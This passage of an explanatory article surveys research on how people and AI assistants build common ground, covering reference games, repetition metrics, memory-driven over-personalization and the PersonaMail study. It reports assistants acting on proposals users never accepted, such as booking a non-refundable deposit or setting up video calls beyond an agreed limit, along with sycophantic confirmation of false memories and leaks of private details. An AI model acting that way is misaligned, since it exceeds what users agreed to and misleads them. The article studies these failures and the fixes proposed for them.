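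The two sets of messages also asked for different things. In the shrinking version, the first message asked what each picture showed and how the pictures were arranged, and the second asked only for the arrangement. The constant-length version asked how the new arrangement compared with the old one, which takes more words to answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a question's length from the effect of its content. It does show that the models' earlier descriptions, which the user had already thanked them for, were not enough to shorten later replies. An assistant's replies to Marta might get shorter because her messages have, whether or not the two of them have settled anything.

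### Matching baskets with a model

In Ryskin's experiments, the simulated user never misunderstood a description or asked for clarification. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a fuller version of the tangram game, with real partners who could write to each other as much as they liked. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text.) A director saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. A matcher, who also had a few extra baskets as decoys, tried to put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same 12 baskets, in a new order each time.

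The researchers filled each role with either a person or GPT-5.2, which gave four kinds of pair and 89 pairs in all. The table shows the average change per round in accuracy and in the number of words typed. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy per round (percentage points) | Words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0* | −74.9* |
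| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3* | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3* | −24.7 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 | −129.1 |

Only the human pairs became more accurate while using fewer words. Their accuracy rose from about 80% to above 90%, while that of the model pairs fell from 92% to 77%. The model pairs used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as people did, and 1,384 in the last. Pairs in which a person directed a model had the largest drop in words, but the drop varied too much between pairs to count as a trend, and these pairs used the most words in every round.

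Human matchers usually answered a description with "done" or "got it". GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description and often added a confirming question, even for baskets that nobody could confuse. As director, it sometimed added new details to a description that had already worked, described the wrong basket, or lost its place in the order. Some of its human matchers asked clarifying questions early on and then gave up. One human pair could identify a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there would understand.

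To measure whether pairs reused their wording, Zeng and colleagues took the content words in the description of each basket, leaving out words such as "the" and "with", and calculated:

**overlap = (content words shared with the previous round's description) ÷ (content words in this round's description)**

Suppose the first description is "round brown basket with a thick dark handle", which has six content words. The table shows three things the director might say in the next round.

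| Second description | Content words | Shared with the first | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "round brown basket with a thick dark handle" | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| "dark handle" | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| "dark handle, wide rim" | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The overlap measure penalises new words but not dropped ones, so a director who repeats everything scores the same as one who has settled on a short name. Overlap therefore means little without description length. Pairs of models reused at least 60% of their wording from round to round, as much as human pairs or more, but their descriptions stayed at about 37 content words per basket. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, overlap fell by about 0.1 per round because the model kept introducing new wording.

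On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability. GPT-5.2's average ratings were below 3 for almost all of these qualities.

### Fifty rounds of tangrams

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used tangrams and a simpler exchange. In each round, the director sent one description of one figure, the matcher chose from a grid of ten, and both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice. Partners swapped roles after each round. Over 50 rounds, each figure came up five times, once in each block of ten. The model was GPT-5, and the people did not know whether their partner was human.

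| | Accuracy, first block to last | Words per description | Overlap with the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| One of each | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | About 0.23 to 0.30 |

The pairs of models went from picking the right figure about half the time to almost never missing, and their accuracy had already reached 86% by the second block. They did this by repeating long descriptions almost word for word, and the descriptions got only two words shorter over 50 rounds.

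The overlap figures exaggerate how much better the models were at keeping to an agreed wording. Jones and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different words two descriptions share by the number of different words that appear in either. A pair that shortens a description of 20 different words to six of those words scores 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3, although every word in the new description came from the old one. The same pair would score 1 on Zeng's measure. The Jaccard index therefore lowers human pairs' scores for shortening their descriptions, which shows they have an agreement, but not the scores of models that repeat themselves in full.

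The mixed pairs improved a little but remained far behind the others. GPT-5 mostly described the figures as arrangements of shapes, whereas people compared them to things, as in "the ice skater". Such comparisons made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs, against 5% between two copies of GPT-5. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. When GPT-5 directed a person, it was no more likely to keep its wording after a correct choice than after a mistake. Human speakers in Hawkins's games, by contrast, shortened their descriptions after a positive response.

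Some of these differences are matters of style, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the prompt told GPT-5 to make comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them over the game. Its messages then became as short as those in human pairs, and it began to keep wording that had worked. Yet the mixed pairs were only slightly more accurate than with the original prompt and still much less accurate than human pairs, who also reused more of each other's words. With the new prompt, 59% of the model's partners thought it was human, compared with 12% with the original. Short, natural-sounding messages are therefore poor evidence that the two sides understand each other.

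Jones and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from differences in how people and models see the figures. Two people can settle on "the ice skater" because both can see a skater, and two copies of GPT-5 both see the same thing, even if it isn't a skater. This is plausible and would explain why people did well with people and models with models, but the experiments did not test it directly.

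An earlier study by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi (2024) had a similar result about length. According to Zeng and colleagues, they had four models play a photograph game with simulated partners. As matchers, the models could often follow descriptions that grew shorter, but as directors they were worse at producing them. The best prompt Hua and Artzi tried was an instruction to write shorter and shorter messages with consistent wording. A model that shortens its messages because it was prompted to will presumably do so whether or not its partner has understood. Models can also learn to shorten their messages through training that rewards both brevity and success.

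### Why the two studies disagree about pairs of models

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues found that pairs of models said noticeably less at the end than at the beginning, although the pairs got worse over time in the first study and much better in the second. Zeng and colleagues treat shorter descriptions as part of forming a conceptual pact, so they don't count a long description repeated in every round. Jones and colleagues accept rising accuracy and stable wording as evidence of a convention, even without shorter descriptions.

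Several differences in design could explain the accuracy results. Jones's pairs learned after every description whether it had worked, while Zeng's saw a score only at the end of a round, after placing 12 baskets. Jones's pairs also started at 56% accuracy, with many mistakes to learn from. Zeng's started at 92%, which left little room to improve, although this wouldn't explain why they got worse. Some errors by Zeng's pairs had nothing to do with wording, since a director that loses its place in a sequence of 12 baskets will fail however well it describes them. Jones's directors had no sequence to follow.

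The instructions may have mattered too. Zeng's prompt included the line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although every round used the same 12 in a new order. A model that took this literally had good reason to describe each basket from scratch. The prompt also required the matching model to prepare a question for every basket, if only to confirm a feature, which probably explains some of the needless checking. When the researchers removed the communication rules and the instruction to reason step by step, accuracy still fell, from 100% to 75%. But the line about different baskets was in another part of the prompt, so it may have remained in that test.

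Finally, Zeng and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly, and Jones and colleagues had left GPT-5's on a low setting. In follow-up games with reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 finished the fourth round at 92% or 100%, compared with 77% without it. The researchers ran each version of these games at most twice, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the decline came from turning reasoning off. The pairs still used more than 1,100 words per round in every version.

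The studies suggest that a model can keep to a description that works, at least when its partner is a copy of itself and feedback is frequent. Results from pairs of different models support Jones's idea that partners need to see things alike. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 matched between 8% and 63% of the baskets, depending on the round and on which model directed. Both studies also found that people and models worked badly together, which matters more for an assistant because its partner is a person.

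### Grounding in ordinary chat

Unlike the basket-sorting task, an ordinary request to an assistant doesn't end with both sides seeing a correct answer. In 2023 Omar Shaikh and colleagues argued that language models tend to presume common ground instead of building it. Suppose Marta writes "put the supplier part first". She might mean the chapter about suppliers in her report or the explanation of the delay in her letter. A colleague would probably ask which one. A model that presumes common ground picks one meaning and rewrites a page, and if that was the wrong one, Marta finds out only by reading the page.

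In 2025, Shaikh and other colleagues studied real conversations, including Bing Chat logs, and labelled the moves people and models made to establish understanding, such as asking for clarification. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, models initiated such moves far less often than people did, and early failures predicted poor performance later in the conversation.

In the basket game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation constantly, but there the prompt told it to ask, and an ordinary user's request normally doesn't. In both cases, how much the model checks seems to depend little on how much checking the other person needs. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the model isn't adjusting to the grounding criterion, the level of understanding that the task requires.

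*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines how people and a model deal with misunderstandings when they have to solve a problem together. A helper who could see a pattern of four tiles told a worker which of 24 tiles to place where. Each of the four puzzles used the same four tiles in a new pattern. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In half of the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's board as it changed.

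Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, but they did not get better with practice in either condition. Human helpers who could see the board used fewer words with each successive puzzle, as people do with each other. GPT-4.1 did not do this when it could see the board, and kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even after "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

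When the model was the helper and couldn't see the board, its messages got shorter over the four puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of effort to establish understanding. When one person asked whether a placement was right, the model answered that it couldn't see their progress and went straight on to the next tile. Judged by word count alone, this would have looked like growing efficiency, so judging an assistant by whether its replies get shorter is risky.

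GPT-4.1 also failed to carry over corrections. One person told it to turn a cream tile by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle it placed the same tile without turning it, and the person had to correct it again. Marta would find this more annoying than repeated descriptions she no longer needed. She can skim a long recap, but if the assistant keeps putting a "u" in Ms Lindqvist's surname after she has corrected it, she has to catch the misspelling every time.

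People did much of the adapting. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it used code numbers to move tiles and mentioned them in its messages, and some helpers began writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". One of Zeng's human directors likewise adopted the model's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, while the model kept bringing back details the director had dropped. The shared terms in these pairs came from the model, and the person had to remember what they meant. The numbers didn't shorten GPT-4.1's messages either, because it kept adding the tile's description.

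### Measuring needless repetition

Researchers who want to reduce repetition need a way to tell which repetition is needless. Voice assistants are a good place to look, because a caller can't skip over a recap. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated calls about airline bookings, staff benefits and office computing. One of their measures, conversation progression, asks whether the assistant moved the call forward. It covers four kinds of fault:

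- looking something up again without a reason;
- forgetting what the caller has said, for example by asking for it again;
- restating information that the assistant has already given;
- asking vague questions, or failing to ask when the request is ambiguous.

Restatement covers only what the assistant has already told the caller, including repeated explanations, repeated status updates and recaps in several turns. A single recap at the very end of the conversation doesn't count. Reading a booking code back for the first time shouldn't count either, because it repeats the caller's words. This matters because the benchmark's accuracy measures penalise an assistant that goes ahead without a required confirmation.

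A reminder in the middle of a call is harder to classify. Clark and Brennan's expert, who says "the small blue cap we talked about before?", has a good reason to restate something. If a caller spends five minutes looking for a passport, a short reminder of the two flights on offer would help, but it looks like a fault under the definition.

The scoring only partly penalizes a single harmless restatement. An AI model, GPT-5.2, rates each kind of fault from 3 (none) to 1 (several, or one that derailed the call), and such a restatement gets a 2. Across the 12 systems, 39% of conversations had no fault, 42% had minor ones and 19% had serious ones. These figures combine all four kinds of fault, so they don't show how common restatement was. Two human raters agreed only moderately on whether a conversation passed (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and the model agreed with them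 slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.66).

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, avoid having a judge decide what is needless. Their program splits each answer into sentences and turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which can be pictured as a direction in space. It then keeps track of how certain the conversation has made things in each direction. A sentence relevant to the question raises the certainty in its own direction, and the gain is:

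**gain = ½ × ln(certainty after ÷ certainty before)**

Suppose certainty starts at 1 in every direction and each fully relevant sentence adds 1. The first time the assistant tells Marta that the report is due on Friday, the gain is ½ × ln 2, or about 0.35. Repeating it raises certainty from 2 to 3, for a gain of ½ × ln 1.5, or about 0.20. The third time, the gain is only 0.14. If Marta had asked how the report was going, a sentence about which chapters are finished would be just as relevant and would add the full 0.35, while a sentence unrelated to her question would add nothing.

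Each repetition therefore adds less to the score, but it always adds something. A reply that repeats the date and then lists the finished chapters gains 0.55, while one that only lists the chapters gains 0.35. He and colleagues designed the measure to track how much useful information builds up, and it does that fairly well. In 66% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the collection, people preferred the conversation with the higher score. The measure is less suitable for deciding whether an assistant should have left something out, because saying more never lowers the score.

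Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured repetition directly in conversations where a user makes a request that looks harmful and then explains its harmless purpose over several turns. For each request, they listed about 18 pieces of information that would meet the user's real need and recorded which ones each reply supplied. Redundancy is the share of items in a reply that earlier replies had covered. If a reply supplies six items and earlier replies had covered four of them, its redundancy is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

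Of the 14 models, GPT-5-mini had the highest redundancy and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest. On average, GPT-5-mini's first replies also covered the most of the checklist, at 38%, and GPT-OSS-120B's covered the least, at 11%. A model that gives a full answer at the start has fewer new things left to say, which accounts for some of its repetition.

Some user messages in these conversations also invited repetition because they only reworded the original request. Repeating the answer in different words is a reasonable response to someone who asks the same question twice. Zheng and colleagues could identify what each user had already received, but that doesn't show whether the user had taken it in. If Marta asks again when the report is due, she still needs the assistant to repeat the date, even though it is already in the conversation.

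## What goes wrong when an assistant carries memories into a new conversation?

If Marta starts a new conversation next week and asks when the report is due, the model will have the date only if the software has saved it and passed it along, as persistent memory does. This spares her from repeating herself, but the assistant can now bring up something that doesn't belong in the answer, or treat something she never accepted as settled.

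### From one conversation to the next

A memory system writes entries, retrieves some of them for a new request and gives them to the model to use. A language model usually writes the entries, but systems differ in what they store. According to Chen and colleagues, Mem0 picks out important facts, compares them with similar entries it already holds, then adds, updates or deletes entries. A-Mem keeps linked notes on the exchanges themselves. Other systems maintain a single running profile of the user.

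The system usually turns a new request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fetches the few entries whose numbers are closest. If Marta asks for help with the market report, an entry such as "market report moved to 12 June" will probably come up because both mention the report. A profile doesn't need this search because it is short enough to pass along whole.

ChatGPT has two memory settings, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. One covers details the user has asked it to remember, and the other lets it draw on past chats, though it doesn't remember every detail of them. OpenAI says remembered information can also be stored in other places, including a memory summary, files and connected apps. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget something has to remove it from every place it is stored, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved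 from it.

Claude saves individual topics during a chat, either on its own or when the user asks, as Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* explains. In the page's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the next conversation starts with that information. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

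Developers mainly report how well their assistants remember. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy. Judging by their names, these measures don't cover whether users welcomed a memory in an answer or had consented.

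### Memories that don't belong in the answer

An assistant over-personalizes when it uses what it remembers about a user where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OP-Bench* with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users. They distinguish three forms. The questions below are adapted from the benchmark, and the replies are made up.

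| Form | What the assistant knows | What the user asks | Over-personalized reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The user often talks about cooking | How HTTP differs from HTTPS | Explains web security with the user's recipes |
| Sycophancy | Nothing about studying abroad | Whether it remembers being told about a year in Germany | "Of course, you loved it there!" |
| Repetition | The user often talks about working from home | How to stay productive, then how to focus, then how to avoid distractions | Recommends the same morning routine three times |

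The benchmark also tests sycophancy about facts and values, such as agreeing with a false claim because it fits the user's views. An AI judge scored irrelevance and sycophancy, and a program scored repetition by measuring how similar the answers to related questions were. The table shows some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is best. MemU is one of the more elaborate memory systems.

| | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
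|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, unrelated question | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Irrelevance, misleading question | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Sycophancy about facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Sycophancy about values | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Sycophancy about false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

Every model did best without memory. Adding memory lowered the average score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system.

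Part of this result follows from the design. A model without memories can't mention them, so its near-perfect scores for irrelevance mean little. Reviewers also kept a question only if the reply written with memory seemed inappropriate next to the one written without it, so the benchmark can't measure how often memory spoils ordinary answers. Its comparison of memory systems is more useful. On a separate test of recall, a system called MemOS got 77.9% of answers right, against 48.7% for simple retrieval. On *OP-Bench*, simple retrieval did better, scoring 56.0 against 41.9 for MemOS.

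Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. Memory systems fetched entries even when they held nothing relevant, and models gave the fetched text more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Fetching only close matches wouldn't solve the problem. If a basketball player asks how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging, memories of the player's own training are close in meaning to the question but irrelevant. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering or condensing the memories before the model used them. The methods that helped most raised *OP-Bench* scores by up to 20%, but often lowered recall, by as much as 8.5%.

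A good assistant would decide what to do with each memory, and Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested that decision directly. They gave models a request and a stored preference and asked for one of three labels:

- **Ignore**: the preference has no bearing on the request. In their example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to.
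- **Support**: the preference may shape part of the answer, alongside general suggestions, as it might if the same person wanted music for a dinner party.
- **Dominate**: the answer should follow the preference, as it should if they wanted a gym playlist to their taste.

People chose the right label 95% of the time. The four models did so between 38% and 66% of the time, although the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. The gap was widest when the right label was "ignore", which people chose 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38% of the time. When there were several preferences to label at once, people labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

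Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The scores of the three larger models fit this conclusion (38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest at 6%.

Their remedy uses the wording of the request as evidence. The model lists aims the user might have and writes the request that someone with each aim would have sent. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep audio is evidence against that aim. The method also considers how plausible each aim is given the stored preferences. It raised the share of correctly handled preferences from 40% to 52% on the benchmark, and from 55% to 83% on failures collected from a commercial assistant.

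### True, relevant and still unwelcome

A memory can bear on a request and still be embarrassing to hear about. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested this with 200 user histories built from more than a million anonymised social-media events, which a model had extended with invented posts, messages and chats. They looked for three kinds of misuse:

- Socially inappropriate: someone asks for a hotel, and the answer brings up their interest in facial surgery.
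- Irrelevant: someone asks how language models work, and the explanation opens with their taste in food.
- Repetitive: the assistant has already used a preference several times and keeps steering answers back to it. Someone who likes pottery, for instance, might get pottery ideas for a birthday, a holiday and a rainy afternoon.

Across eight combinations of a model and a way of giving it the history, scores ranged from 74.9% to 87.3% for avoiding irrelevant memories and from 80.5% to 98.2% for avoiding repetition in chat. Keeping quiet about a sensitive event such as a divorce was harder, with scores between 38.0% and 77.3%.

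Whether a model did better with the whole history or with a profile it had written itself depended on the model. Across the tests of irrelevant, sensitive and off-limits information, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the whole history and 71.0% with only its profile, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% and 69.9%. Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers about sensitive events when it had the whole history, compared with 6.5% when it used its profile. *OP-Bench* compared memory with no history at all, so these results don't contradict it.

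Jiang and colleagues then swapped the profiles. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's profile than with its own, while Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's. Gemini's improvement therefore didn't come from leaving sensitive events out of its notes. The researchers think that GPT-5.5 treats everything in a profile as safe to use, while Gemini treats it more as background. If so, developers can't learn much about how a memory system will behave with one model by testing it with another.

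### What gets lost in the notes

A short profile also loses details. When GPT-5.5 updated its profile, it dropped or reworded about 14.4% of the lines each time. With the default limit on length, 83.1% of the ideas were still there at the end, but the exact wording often was not. Losing the wording matters for conceptual pacts, the names that two partners settle on for things. If Marta and her assistant have been calling part of the report "the awkward chapter", a profile that says "the chapter on suppliers" keeps the idea but loses the name.

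Memories also go out of date. GPT-5.5 still relied on a short-lived interest after it had expired in 51.4% of answers when using Mem0 and 25.7% when using its own profile.

Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, asked how well different kinds of notes preserve the common ground of a conversation. They wrote 400 questions about recorded dialogues in which pairs of people explored rooms or compared pictures. A typical question is what colour the sofa was in the second house the speaker visited. The answer depends on the order of events and who did what, which a list of facts about a person can easily omit. Some questions were about things a speaker only implied. For example, someone who asks whether their partner's bathroom has a pink towel has probably seen a bathroom with one.

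The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered correctly about the room-exploring dialogues, as judged by an AI model.

| What the model could see | Order of events | Location | Features | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue | 32% | 38% | 44% | 20% |
| A summary | 28% | 26% | 25% | 18% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 24% | 16% | 18% | 26% |
| A structured record of things, relations and events | 36% | 34% | 30% | 22% |

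People answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in a check. Answers based on the summary were worse than answers based on the whole dialogue for every kind of question. The structured record came closest to the whole dialogue, but it also fell well short in dialogues about comparing pictures. Llama had trouble even with the whole dialogue, so the notes can explain only part of its errors. Larger models that read the whole dialogue did better, but none scored above 56% on any kind of question, and all of these models are now old.

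### Whether the user ever agreed

Even an accurate summary of what one person said can leave out whether the other accepted it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of whether assistants keep track of this, an ability they call grounding awareness. In each of the 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and at least two weeks later a request comes up that the arrangement might cover. Half the scenarios concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the user might hand over or conventions for doing things.

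In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations without asking whenever the user's calendar is free. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. What the assistant should do depends on how the user answered its offer.

| User's response to the offer | What the assistant should do about the drinks |
|---|---|
| Accepts it as the default | Accept the invitation |
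| Ignores it and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans | Ask first |
| Accepts it, then later asks to be consulted | Ask first |
| Accepts it only for friends from painting class | Ask first |

In a fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. The later request is the same in all five versions. With 160 scenarios, this gives 800 test cases, each set within a history of 18 conversations over several months.

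Counting correct answers one by one would reward an assistant that always asks, because asking is usually right. Chen and colleagues therefore score cases in pairs. For each scenario, they compare the version in which the user accepted with the version in which the user ignored the offer:

**sensitivity = pairs with both actions right ÷ all pairs**

An assistant that always accepts invitations or always asks gets one of the two right and scores nothing for the pair. An assistant that chose randomly between acting and asking, with equal probability, would get both right a quarter of the time, for a sensitivity of 0.25.

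Four models, each tested with four memory systems, with the full history and with no history, scored between 0.00 and 0.23. They tended to favor the same choice whatever the user had said. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, carried out between 72% and 84% of ignored proposals when it used a memory system. These were small, fast models, so larger ones may do better. But letting DeepSeek's model reason before acting raised its sensitivity with the full history only from 0.06 to 0.16.

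Good recall did not help much either. With the same Qwen model, MemOS scored 0.75 on a test of keeping facts up to date but 0.11 on sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues scored limited agreements in the same way, by pairing a request within the limit with one outside it. The best score was 0.43. In one scenario, the user agreed to video calls "with Leah only". With the full history available, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor.

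### How false common ground gets into memory

Chen and colleagues measured false common ground as the share of user-ignored proposals that the assistant carried out. They then added the text of the assistant's proposals to each memory system's stored data, first alone and then with a note of whether the user had accepted. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Memory system | Original memory | With proposal text | With proposal text and status |
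|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 26% | 53% | 29% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 52% | 31% |
| MemOS | 34% | 46% | 30% |
| LangMem | 27% | 55% | 34% |

Storing more of the conversation made the errors more common. In one case, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically and the user had ignored the offer. When a booking later required a non-refundable $95 deposit, three models using MemOS asked the user first. With the text of the offer added to their memory, all three booked without asking. Recording the offer's status reversed most of the increase in errors but did not reliably bring the error rate below its original level.

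The missing status can get lost at each step:

- **Writing.** An assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user responded by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored this as a preference for author-narrated audiobooks. All four models then followed it when buying another book, and Qwen cited "your preference for author narration".
- **Retrieval.** A-Mem had stored enough to tell accepted proposals from ignored ones in 94% of pairs, but never retrieved it. Replies such as "sure, go ahead" contain few words that a search about invitations or refunds would match.
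- **Use.** With the full history available, most errors happened even though the evidence was there.

A memory that keeps only the user's messages can also leave out what the user agreed to. If Marta answers "yes, do that", a record of her words doesn't show what "that" was. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's memory of past chats left out the model's replies, and he was relieved that this made bad replies less likely to affect later chats.

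Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory. Of the ignored proposals these agents had stored, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. The agents' sensitivity was at most 0.21. They also made the opposite mistake, especially with DeepSeek's model, which asked users to confirm arrangements they had already accepted 68% of the time in Hermes and 89% in OpenJarvis.

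### Keeping a record of agreements

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing memory system and needs no training. After each conversation, a model updates a ledger of arrangements, recording who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, any limits, and the words in the conversation that support the entry. A proposal stays pending until the user accepts it. Before the assistant does something with consequences, such as sending a message or buying something, a check compares the action with the ledger and blocks it if the arrangement is pending or doesn't apply. Another check searches the original conversations for anything the ledger missed.

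| Sensitivity with | DeepSeek, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.49 |
| Mem0 | 0.07 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.49 |
| A-Mem | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.09 → 0.53 |
| MemOS | 0.21 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.41 |
| LangMem | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.21 → 0.51 |

The models acted without the user's agreement in 8% to 13% of the relevant cases, down from 22% to 57%. They still got at least one of the pair wrong about half the time.

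The ledger may matter less than the checks. Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that applied the same checks and could search the old conversations but kept no ledger. With MemOS, the ledger raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44, but Qwen's rose only from 0.36 to 0.41, which could be chance.

Real conversations are also less clear than the scenarios. The researchers examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real chats. Users explicitly accepted only 7.3% of them, ignored 24.3%, and in 41.3% of cases carried on in a way that built on the proposal. In the theory of grounding, carrying on can count as acceptance, but it may cover only the task at hand. If an assistant offers to register someone for in-person sessions from now on and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address," the user has accepted this session but not necessarily later ones.

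### When "as we agreed" is true

Chen and colleagues tested assistants' actions, not their phrasing, but the same missing fact determines whether some phrases are true. Suppose Marta's assistant suggests on Monday that it leave the supplier's name out of client emails, and on Thursday she asks for a new draft.

| What Marta did on Monday | What the assistant could say on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Agreed to it for all client emails | Nothing, or "I've left out the supplier's name, as we agreed" |
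| Changed the subject | "I've left out the supplier's name, as I suggested on Monday. Is that all right?" |
| Agreed to it for Ms Lindqvist only, and the draft is for another client | "Should I leave out the supplier's name here too?" |

An entry such as "Marta prefers not to name suppliers" fits all three situations, so a model that relies on it can't choose between these sentences. "As I suggested" is safer than "as we agreed" because the memory only has to record who made the proposal. But it is a poor default, because if Marta did agree, being told with every draft that this was only a suggestion would make her wonder whether the assistant had registered her answer.

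As a compromise, an assistant can act without the user's agreement and state what it assumed, but people disagree about when this is acceptable. Most disputes between Chen and colleagues' human annotators and the official answers were over such cases. Counting them as correct raised Hermes's sensitivity with Qwen from 0.21 to 0.37. Acting first does little harm in an email draft, because Marta can put the name back before sending, but after a non-refundable booking, stating the assumption comes too late.

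## Can an assistant write to someone the user already knows?

For an assistant to write her ten-word note to Tom, Marta would have to explain that he was beside her when the supplier rang, that he knows which report she means, and that the two of them don't bother with greetings. That explanation would be much longer than the note. The letter to Ms Lindqvist is easier to delegate because the assistant needs only two dates and a reason to write a decent draft. So the closer the relationship, the more Marta has to tell the assistant, even though there is less to write. Researchers have tried to get around this by having assistants ask the user better questions or read the user's old mail.

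### Putting a relationship into a prompt

*PersonaMail* began with observations of eight people writing 24 emails with AI tools, including Google's Gemini. The emails were awkward ones, such as requests for a raise or messages ending a collaboration.

Some participants wrote long prompts full of background but still left out what mattered. One called the recipient a "best friend" without describing the friendship, and the draft got the tone wrong. Others typed a single word such as "polite" or "casual" and got a tone they hadn't intended. Seven of the eight participants thought the ready-made tone settings in some tools were too rigid or not expressive enough.

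People rarely have to describe how they talk to a friend, and one participant reported spending 20 minutes thinking about such nuances before writing. A single tone label may also not fit a whole email. One participant, who wanted a supervisor to pay for equipment, planned to open informally and then justify the request more formally. One person replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting every time because none of the tools saved the preference.

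PersonaMail replaces the blank prompt with a set of questions. Its designers reviewed 97 papers and drew up 14 factors that affect tone, such as familiarity, rank and the wish to avoid a bad outcome. The user describes the task, picks from suggested answers about the relevant factors, and can add details such as "We are familiar, but not close enough to discuss personal matters." The system then writes a draft in labelled parts, so the user can, for example, make an apology warmer without changing the rest. The user can save the answers as an "anchor" for similar recipients.

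Sixteen people each wrote one email with Gemini and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail, which used the same Gemini model. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, against 4.31 for Gemini's. After revision, the averages were 6.94 for PersonaMail and 6.12 for Gemini. They covered about 11 factors with PersonaMail and fewer than three in their own prompts.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
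|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | 6:02 | 10:21 | 4:18 |
| Revising the draft | 9:22 | 7:30 | 4:37 |
| Total | 15:24 | 17:51 | 8:55 |

The first email took about two and a half minutes longer with PersonaMail. People saved time on later emails by reusing their saved answers, changing fewer than two on average. But the study used related tasks, such as one participant's three refusals to people close to them. Emails in a normal inbox vary more, so saved answers would fit less often.

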